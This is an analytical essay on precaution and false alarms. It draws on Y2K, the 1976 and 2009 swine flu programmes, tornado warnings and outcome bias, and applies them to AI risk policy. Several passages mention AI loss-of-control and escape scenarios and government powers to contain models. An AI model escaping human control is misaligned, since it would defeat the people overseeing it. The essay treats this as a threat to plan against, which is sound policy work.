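The full number of Y2K failures is unknown. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had reported many. Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to discuss their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

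#### The countries that did little

The economist John Quiggin was one of the few Australian commentators who doubted the danger of the Y2K bug beforehand. In *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004), he argues that most of the money spent preparing for it was wasted. He would have repaired a few critical systems and fixed the rest when they broke, which he calls "fix on failure".

His main evidence is that places that prepared late or barely at all had little trouble. Italy's official committee first met in February 1999, and Eastern European countries almost ignored the problem. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, yet neither country had a serious breakdown. Many small American businesses had also done little, and they were fine.

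Quiggin also argues that people could have predicted that the Y2K bug would do little damage. The consultancy Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, because many organisations began their 2000 accounting year early and many systems processed future dates. No critical system failed that year, so Quiggin's best estimate was that none would fail in 2000 either.

The absence of serious failures in 1999 is strong evidence against a mass breakdown but weaker evidence against a handful of serious failures. If six were coming, each with an independent 35% chance of striking in 1999, there was still about an 8% chance of seeing none that year. Repairs already made at large organisations also reduced the number of failures in 1999.

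People who credit the repairs have several answers to the comparison with Italy:

- Italy spent more than its reputation suggests, about $97 per telephone line in 1999 against $195 in the United States.
- Late starters used tools and knowledge that others had paid for. In 1996 repairs were expected to cost $1 to $2 per line of code, but the price fell to a few cents.
- Many countries turned their clocks back, kept extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation.
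- Multinational companies repaired systems in countries whose governments did little.

The spending comparison leaves out the years before 1999, when the United States was already spending heavily, so the true gap was probably wider. Quiggin answers the point about late starters by asking why Australia didn't wait as well. A small country could have waited, but the cheap tools existed only because somebody had started early. He also doubts that knowledge could spread so easily if engineers really had to check a vast number of devices one by one. The International Y2K Cooperation Center says the early checks showed which few kinds of equipment were at risk, so later teams could skip the rest.

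Thomas and Quiggin both have a stake in the answer, since Thomas led international year 2000 services at the consultancy Deloitte and Quiggin had published his prediction. They disagree less in practice than it sounds, because Quiggin accepts that organisations had to repair systems that depended critically on dates. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, he complains about a government body that had no such systems but whose staff were told to check even the microwave ovens.

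Waiting to fix a fault until it causes a failure works if someone notices the failure quickly and can undo the harm. When 800 slot machines stopped at a Delaware racetrack, the track lost little by having waited. The women given wrong test results could not reverse the decisions they had made. The evidence therefore supports thorough repairs where an error could stay hidden or do permanent harm, and a cheaper approach elsewhere. Nobody has worked out how the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on Y2K were divided between these two kinds of case. Australia's official account of its Y2K effort, which cost an estimated A$12 billion, was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

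The Senate committee defended the spending by pointing to what experts had said in 1998 and early 1999. This is the right test, because a decision should be judged on what was known at the time. Judging it by its outcome is a common error called outcome bias. By the same test, the money spent checking chips in late 1999 is harder to defend, because the forecast failure rate had already fallen sharply.

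#### Who had a reason to object?

Supporters of the millennium bug repairs could claim success whatever happened. BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* quotes the computer scientist Anthony Finkelstein, who compared them to someone selling tiger repellent in a London high street and taking credit for the lack of tiger attacks. Quiggin thinks the incentives favoured repairing everything. A manager who recommended waiting would gain little if right and might be sued if wrong, while a manager who repaired everything risked almost nothing.

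*A precautionary tale* (Phillimore and Davison, 2002) describes the effort to fix the year 2000 computer bug as the precautionary principle in action, championed by companies and governments that routinely oppose the principle on issues such as global warming. The paper also notes that there was little discussion afterwards of whether the spending was justified. The usual answer was that it had been worth it to be on the safe side.

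The year 2000 date change had some advantages over climate change as a cause for action. It had a deadline, engineers knew how to remove the fault, and the organisations that paid for repairs were mostly the ones that would have suffered the failures. Frontier AI has none of these advantages, so companies are less likely to overspend on preparing for AI disasters than they were on preparing for the date change, unless the law makes them pay for the harm they cause to others.

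Quiggin suggests appointing official sceptics, like the "devil's advocate" who once argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church, and properly evaluating preventive programmes afterwards. He admits that probably neither measure would have stopped the overspending.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

One case can't show how often precaution turns out to be needless. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and found that only four were. Hansen and Tickner explain the method in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency.

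A case qualified only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with at least 67% confidence that the activity did not pose that risk. The researchers relied first on international scientific panels, then on national ones, and read the journals themselves if neither had reported.

About a third of the 88 alleged false alarms were real dangers, such as acid rain. Scientists had not settled another third, such as the health effects of mobile phones. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation, such as the supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism, and cases where critics had considered only part of the risk.

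All four confirmed cases were American. Officials had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because they expected a crop disease to return, required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, and were slow to allow food irradiation. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak at an army base.

The review counts the swine flu scare as a false alarm because the epidemic never came. But the virus existed and one infected soldier had died, so it could also have been a real danger that happened not to spread. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease reappeared, but others thought distributing it would then take too long.

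Hansen and Tickner's review shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it doesn't support their broader conclusion that fear of needless precaution is misplaced. The review counted four needless precautions, and that number would rise to more than thirty if every unsettled case eventually proved needless. It also included only cases that somebody had complained about, most of them from a few publications. Nobody counted the precautionary rules that drew no complaint, or how many of those were needless, so the review gives no error rate for precautionary rules in general.

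Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, goes further and argues that the researchers classified many uncertain risks as real. For instance, they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as fact, or a statistical association as proof of cause. Such choices would make false alarms harder to find, even if there were many.

### Preparation that is useful in any case

Some of the year 2000 work was useful even where engineers found no faults. Many organisations made their first complete list of their computer systems. The US Defense Department had not known how many critical systems it had. When Thomas spoke to 60 departmental computing directors from one large British group, none was confident they could rebuild key systems without introducing errors. For the first time, emergency managers in all 50 states worked together to prepare for the same event.

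These benefits don't justify unlimited spending, since organisations could have paid for better records without a panic. Haste also did damage. After a hurried system replacement, an Australian utility could no longer send accurate bills, ran out of money and needed a state government rescue. Many companies suddenly gave outside contractors access to sensitive systems.

Still, ordinary benefits can make it worthwhile to prepare for an unlikely event. In the worked example, preparing cost 2 and had a break-even probability of 2.5%. Ordinary benefits worth 1.5 would lower the break-even probability to about 0.6%. The table applies the same idea to AI.

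| Preparation | Use if a disaster threatens | Use if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI agents and what they can access | Officials and companies know what to shut down | Companies find forgotten software and ordinary intrusions |
| Incident reporting | Regulators get early warning | Developers fix everyday faults, and regulators can relax needless rules |
| Security for model weights | Terrorists and hostile states can't easily steal a dangerous model | Companies protect their trade secrets |
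| Trained public staff | Government can judge a warning | Government buys and checks its own AI systems better |
| Power to halt a model | Officials can stop it | Almost none |
| Licence for every release | Developers have time to add safeguards | None, and useful products arrive later |

Near-miss reporting needs some legal protection to work. Before 2000, Congress limited the liability of companies that shared in good faith information about their Year 2000 computer problems, and eased antitrust concerns about competitors sharing it. A similar law for AI near misses would be cheap.

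#### Planning for many crises at once

Governments usually rank possible disasters by likelihood and damage, then prepare for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. Capability-based planning, which defence planners already use, starts from the abilities a government would need across many crises.

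Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply this method to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They wrote 28 scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They varied features such as whether anyone intends the harm, rather than choosing the most likely scenarios. They also listed 65 capabilities, each an action on a particular target, such as containing the deployment of a model.

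For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, a rater judges whether the capability would apply, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. The rater then scores its effectiveness and its harm to others from 1 to 3. A capability's "no-regret" score is the share of scenarios in which it applies, is at least moderately effective and does not get the worst score for harm.

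The team has tried the method on 13 capabilities, each rated at most twice, and treats the results as illustrations. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under most decision rules. But when the team counted only actions that could decisively change a crisis, containing deployment ranked first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in only 4%. Raters thought a government could readily improvise only one of the 13 capabilities. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the capabilities together, so lacking one could make the whole response fail.

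That last result is a problem for governments that prepare gradually, since half a set of capabilities may be nearly useless in the worst crises. The "no-regret" label is also too strong. All 28 scenarios are crises, so a high score means that a capability is useful whichever crisis comes, but doesn't account for the possibility that none does. Adding a scenario with no crisis would fix this. Coordination staff would probably still be of some use in that scenario, but the power to cut off a model's computing would not.

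Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments start by naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking their existing contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. Both steps are inexpensive. The method doesn't include a way to decide when a government should invest in more expensive capabilities, or to measure how much of each it already has.

#### Resilience or restriction?

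Narayanan and Kapoor have similar priorities, although they doubt the forecasts of catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they favour resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. They support early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, technical expertise in government and help for defenders who want to use AI.

They would put more of the defence in email filters and other systems that a message has to pass through, rather than restrict who can build or use powerful models. This is partly because a model often has no information about how its answers will be used. For example, a marketer and a fraudster could both ask it for the same persuasive email.

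The year 2000 computer failures offer some support for resilience. Systems turned out to be less tightly connected than many had feared, and operators kept services running while they fixed the faults. That worked because most failures were local. An engineered pathogen could spread before anyone could respond, but better ventilation and disease monitoring would help against both engineered and natural epidemics.

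The value of some resilience measures depends on how AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that encouraging competition and the open release of models, which would help defenders if AI remains an ordinary technology, could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government that takes loss of control seriously would also want powers to contain models and the computing resources they use. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, these were the only capabilities that existential scenarios required and less severe global catastrophes did not. Containment powers have almost no everyday use, so whether they are worth having depends on how likely the worst cases are. Governments can at least keep the cost down by writing the powers into standby rules and practising their use.

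## What does an unnecessary alarm cost those who raised it?

A power to contain AI models is useful only if officials are willing to use it. An official who halts a model, or orders a vaccine, because of a danger that never arrives will have to defend the expense. If false alarms end careers, officials will wait for stronger evidence, and more alarms will come too late.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

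In January and February 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught influenza. One left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died, the public health expert Harvey Fineberg told WNYC Studios. The soldier had a swine flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. Blood tests suggested that the virus had spread to more than 200 recruits, but health officials found no cases in the surrounding towns.

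David Sencer, who directed the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), had to decide quickly because drug companies, which grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the year's supply. If they slaughtered the roosters as usual, they couldn't resume production for several months. On 13 March Sencer recommended buying enough vaccine for the whole population. He argued in his memo that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford, who was fighting for his party's nomination, announced the programme alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines.

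*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes what followed. Its co-author Donald Millar had helped to run the campaign at the CDC. Manufacturers withheld the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for side effects, which made the public suspect that something was wrong with it. Vaccination began in October and reached 45 million people in ten weeks. Then epidemiologists noticed an excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Later estimates put the excess at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations. There was still no sign of a pandemic, and officials stopped the programme on 16 December. On 7 February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

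Califano then asked Fineberg and the political scientist Richard Neustadt to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) judged the decision more harshly than the science. In the closing chapter, *Reflections*, they estimate that the syndrome killed about one vaccinated person in two million, which implies roughly 20 deaths. The 1957 flu pandemic killed at least 70,000 Americans. If there was a 1% chance of another pandemic like it, and the vaccine could have prevented most of the deaths, vaccinating everyone was better than doing nothing.

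But Russell Alexander of the CDC's advisory committee had suggested a third option, storing the vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that only the order for vaccine had a two-week deadline. The decision to inject people could have waited, but Sencer had tied it to the order. He could also have named a trigger for starting the injections, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sceptical state officials later said that, with vaccine in hand, they could have vaccinated their populations within two months of a new outbreak.

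Sencer and Millar answer that health officials feared the virus would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccination. Critics gave the two-month figure after the event, so it deserves some doubt. Still, a stockpile would have removed the slowest step, production.

Alexander had also asked, in Neustadt and Fineberg's words, "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?" Nobody on the committee answered. Officials called a pandemic a strong possibility but refused to estimate its probability, partly because they thought such numbers unscientific. As the months passed without a new case, President Ford therefore had no earlier estimate to compare with the facts. In July a pandemic was still considered possible, and its probability was still "unknown".

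Another adviser, Reuel Stallones, explained the committee's logic as a table with four boxes. There could be a pandemic or not, and a programme or not, and only a pandemic without a programme would harm public health. The table left out side effects and the CDC's reputation. Almost everyone Sencer consulted thought a pandemic was less likely than not, yet as far as Neustadt and Fineberg could discover, no senior official considered how a programme without a pandemic would affect the agency. A television science reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists considered above suspicion, and that it had now lost its innocence. Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that people would accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new, though this was an informed guess with no survey to support it.

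### The pandemic of 2009

In April 2009, a new flu virus with genes from pigs spread from Mexico. Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) compared it with 1976 and observed that the president again risked either neglecting public health or giving people a vaccine they didn't need. This time American officials ordered the vaccine first and decided separately whether to use it, as Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended. About 80 million Americans received it, but most of the doses arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. The paralysis was much rarer, at one or two extra cases per million.

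The World Health Organization (WHO) declared swine flu a pandemic on 11 June 2009. For most people the illness was mild, and critics soon accused the WHO of exaggerating. Two Canadian doctors, quoted in Inside Story, wrote that the WHO had dropped the requirement that a pandemic cause "widespread and severe disease" shortly before a virus appeared that met only the new definition. The British Medical Journal reported in 2010 that some of the experts behind the WHO's planning advice had taken money from companies that made flu drugs.

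Fineberg chaired the official review, which reported in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO, but it criticised the organisation for not measuring the pandemic's severity and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths. Epidemiologists later estimated that the virus killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. So there was a pandemic, but it was less severe than the one governments had prepared for.

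#### Vaccine and masks in France

In 2009, France ordered 94 million doses of swine flu vaccine for a population of about 65 million, because officials expected each person to need two. Fewer than six million people were vaccinated, and the government cancelled 50 million of the doses. Opponents mocked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for years. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, many commentators concluded that she had been right, and she returned to the government that summer as culture minister.

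Her reputation recovered partly because of what happened to France's mask stockpile. In 2009 the state held roughly 1.7 billion masks. By early 2020 it had about 117 million surgical masks for adults and none of the tighter FFP2 masks that hospital staff need. Budget pressure and expiry dates explain much of the decline. In 2013 the government made employers responsible for FFP2 masks. In 2018 tests showed that most of the remaining surgical masks were unusable, and health officials replaced only a small part of them, trusting that they could order more when necessary. The ridicule of 2009 may well have also made large stockpiles unattractive to politicians.

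#### Did the criticism delay the response to Ebola?

Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, after nearly 1,000 people had died. A common explanation is that the organisation had been criticised for overreacting to swine flu in 2009 and was afraid of raising another unnecessary alarm.

The public documents give other reasons for the delay in declaring an Ebola emergency. In internal WHO emails from early June 2014, which the Associated Press obtained in 2015, officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries, damage their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. The WHO had also halved its budget for outbreaks and crises. An independent panel called the delay unjustifiable and blamed, among other things, a slow and reactive culture. The WHO was still willing to declare emergencies in general,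 since it had declared one over polio in May 2014, three months before the Ebola declaration.

People rarely admit to a fear of embarrassment in an email, so the memory of 2009 may still have played some part. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for the competing explanations is much better.

### How people judge a precaution afterwards

Bachelot's reputation rose in 2020 because of a virus that nobody could have foreseen when she ordered the flu vaccine. This is an example of outcome bias, which the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey measured in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988).

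In five studies, students read short descriptions of other people's decisions, some about medicine and some about gambling for money. In one, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Some descriptions ended with the man's recovery and others with his death. Although the students knew everything the doctor knew, they rated the same decision as better thought out, and the person who made it as more competent, when the result was good. Students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, but the outcomes did affect them. In the gambling cases, students also thought better of a choice when the rejected option turned out badly.

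That last result works against anyone who takes precautions, because after a quiet year the rejected option, doing nothing, would have turned out well. The studies used undergraduates and invented cases, but a larger replication in 2023 found the effect again. In real life, judging officials by results is sometimes sensible, because outsiders don't know what an official knew and a long run of bad results is a sign of bad judgement, though a single pandemic that fails to appear is very little evidence of that.

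#### Do voters punish preparation?

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

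Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in the next election cycle alone, and about $15 in total after accounting for interest and the projects' gradual decay. The $15 is an average over past projects, so the next dollar would probably achieve less. Between 1985 and 2004, the US government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

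Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention but seldom hear about it. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the opposite. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief. To check whether people vote the way they answer surveys, they looked at 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put to voters. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of referendums proposed by legislatures in general.

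The two studies are compatible, because a voter can reward prevention in a survey that describes it and ignore it in an election where no candidate or journalist mentions it. That suggests publicity would help an official who prepares quietly. Neither study covers the situation Sencer and Bachelot faced, in which the public knew about the precaution and it appeared to have been unnecessary.

### Do people stop listening?

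Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State, has had so many false alarms that one resident told Nautilus she would now wait to find out whether a siren was real. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. They have studied it most closely with tornadoes, because the US National Weather Service counts its false alarms. About three in four of its tornado warnings are false, and about three in ten tornadoes arrive without a warning.

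The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for the strength of the storm and the length of the warning. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes a forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings were false. He had "no doubt" that a high false-alarm ratio killed people in 2011.

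Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning. In counties where the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking protective action were about 18% lower. But 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area 1 or 2 out of 10, and people in places with many false alarms did not report noticing more of them. If they weren't aware of the false alarms, it's hard to see how the alarms changed their behaviour. Something else about those counties may explain the result, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

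In four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) found that the actual false-alarm ratio in someone's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take shelter. But the average ratio in these counties was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. Because so few places had reliable warnings, the surveys were a weak test of how people would respond to them.

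Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to good or bad warning systems. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a computer. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that compliance fell when 38 of the 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms. The effect was moderate, and a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Decisions were also worse when false alarms were very rare.

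Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, had members of the British public play a game with ten seasons. In each season, players received 500 points and a forecast, and said how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. For one group, about 57% of warnings were false, compared with 28% for the group with accurate forecasts. Players who had seen more false alarms paid less for protection after a warning. Players who had often experienced extreme weather without a warning paid more, whether or not they later received a warning. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the forecast probability.

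False alarms probably reduce people's response to warnings by a modest amount. How much that should worry a forecaster depends on how many more tornadoes would arrive without a warning if false alarms were reduced. Suppose a weather service warns of 70% of tornadoes and half the public takes shelter after a warning, so that 35% of people in a tornado's path are sheltering. If stricter standards cut false alarms but also cut detection to 60%, the share who respond has to rise from 50% to above 58% before more people are sheltering. A moderate cry-wolf effect may not be enough to justify the stricter standards.

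In the worked example, the standby rule would still cost less than preparing at once unless false alarms led officials to ignore more than about a quarter of the trigger's warnings, both true and false. Repeated false alarms could have that large an effect, but the experiments don't suggest that they typically do.

### Warnings about AI

In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several plausible paragraphs, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

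OpenAI's warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, but it was early rather than wrong about language models in general. Within four years anyone could use far better models for free, and Bengio and colleagues now count harms from AI-generated media among the best documented. Since 2019, sceptics have cited GPT-2 as proof that companies exaggerate how powerful their products are. GPT-2 is a weak comparison for Astra, because OpenAI held Astra back in 2026 on the basis of test results, whereas in 2019 it was only guessing what strangers might do with its model.

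The other warning that people still argue about is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. It asked developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No developer paused, Musk started an AI company the same year, and the six months passed without a disaster.

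It would be unfair to call the letter a false alarm on that ground, because it never said a disaster would come within six months. It asked whether society should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and gave no date or probability. That protects it from refutation, but also means the signatories can't claim much credit for predicting the break-ins of 2026. The companies' position has changed. Sam Altman complained in 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, he publicly supported Amodei's essay on slowing the frontier.

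So far, warning about AI early has not hurt well-known scientists much. Months after signing the letter, Bengio took charge of the *International AI Safety Report*. Companies may gain from sounding the alarm, since a dangerous model is also an impressive one, and Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay. Employees take a greater risk. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over its approach to safety, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later dropped the condition. He faced that loss long before anyone could know whether his warnings were justified, so the penalty was for raising an alarm at all.

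The best experimental study of how the public responds to such warnings tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, not how people react when warnings prove unnecessary. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three online experiments. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, and no less concerned about immediate harms. But each person saw the headlines on a single occasion, so the results can't establish the effect of years of unfulfilled warnings. No published experiment appears to have told people about past AI warnings, some right and some wrong, and then measured how they respond to a new one.

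The tornado studies are only a rough guide to AI warnings. A family in Alabama learns within an hour that a tornado warning was false, and may hear several more that spring. A warning that AI could escape human control has no expiry date, so people may lose patience with it even though no one has shown it to be wrong.

### Making a false alarm less costly

Stating a probability is the best-supported remedy. When LeClerc and Joslyn added the chance of freezing to the forecast, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions. In the British game, players who had received unreliable forecasts still paid more for protection as the stated probability rose. Warners are also harder to embarrass over a false alarm if they said the danger probably wouldn't materialise, as astronomers did in 2025 when they mentioned the asteroid's 99% chance of missing Earth. The Global Disaster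 Preparedness Center's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) also recommends openness to limit the loss of trust.

When officials candidly give a low probability, some people will reasonably decline to act on it. Sencer wanted to vaccinate more than 200 million people, and he would have persuaded fewer of them if he had said that a pandemic was unlikely. Being candid about AI is even harder because forecasters disagree enormously, but an official can still say which outcome seems more likely and what a precaution would cost if that outcome occurs.

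Neustadt and Fineberg proposed writing down the assumptions behind a decision in public before making it, so that everyone could check them later. In 1976 these would have included that one dose per person would be enough, that no liability law would be needed, and that everybody could be vaccinated in three months. By the autumn, all of these had failed or were in trouble. In 1977 Congress's auditors similarly proposed set points at which officials would formally reconsider the programme. Nobody has tested either idea in a real emergency. In laboratory experiments, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) found that people who expected to explain how they had reached a judgement used the available information better than people who expected to be assessed only on the result.

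A written record may do less for the warner's reputation. The students in Baron and Hershey's study had all the relevant facts and still judged decisions by their outcomes. A dated memo would probably help most with people whose job is to assess the decision itself, such as auditors, judges and inquiry panels, and Sencer's successors would have had the support of such people.

The last remedy is to announce in advance what would cancel the alarm, which is what Alexander's question asked for. The 1976 programme had no such condition, so it ended because of a side effect, and stopping looked like an admission of guilt. An AI company that withholds a model because of its hacking ability could say which flaws software makers must fix, or which test the safeguards must pass, before release. Someone who warns of a more distant danger can name something that should happen by a certain date if the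 warning is right.

Cancelling too early is dangerous as well. In the spring of 1918, flu broke out among American soldiers several months before the widespread epidemics. A rule that cancelled every precaution after a quiet summer would have left the country exposed that autumn. The condition should therefore end only the measures that are harmful or expensive to continue while people wait. In 1976 that would have meant stopping the injections but keeping the vaccine in cold storage and continuing to test sick people for the virus.
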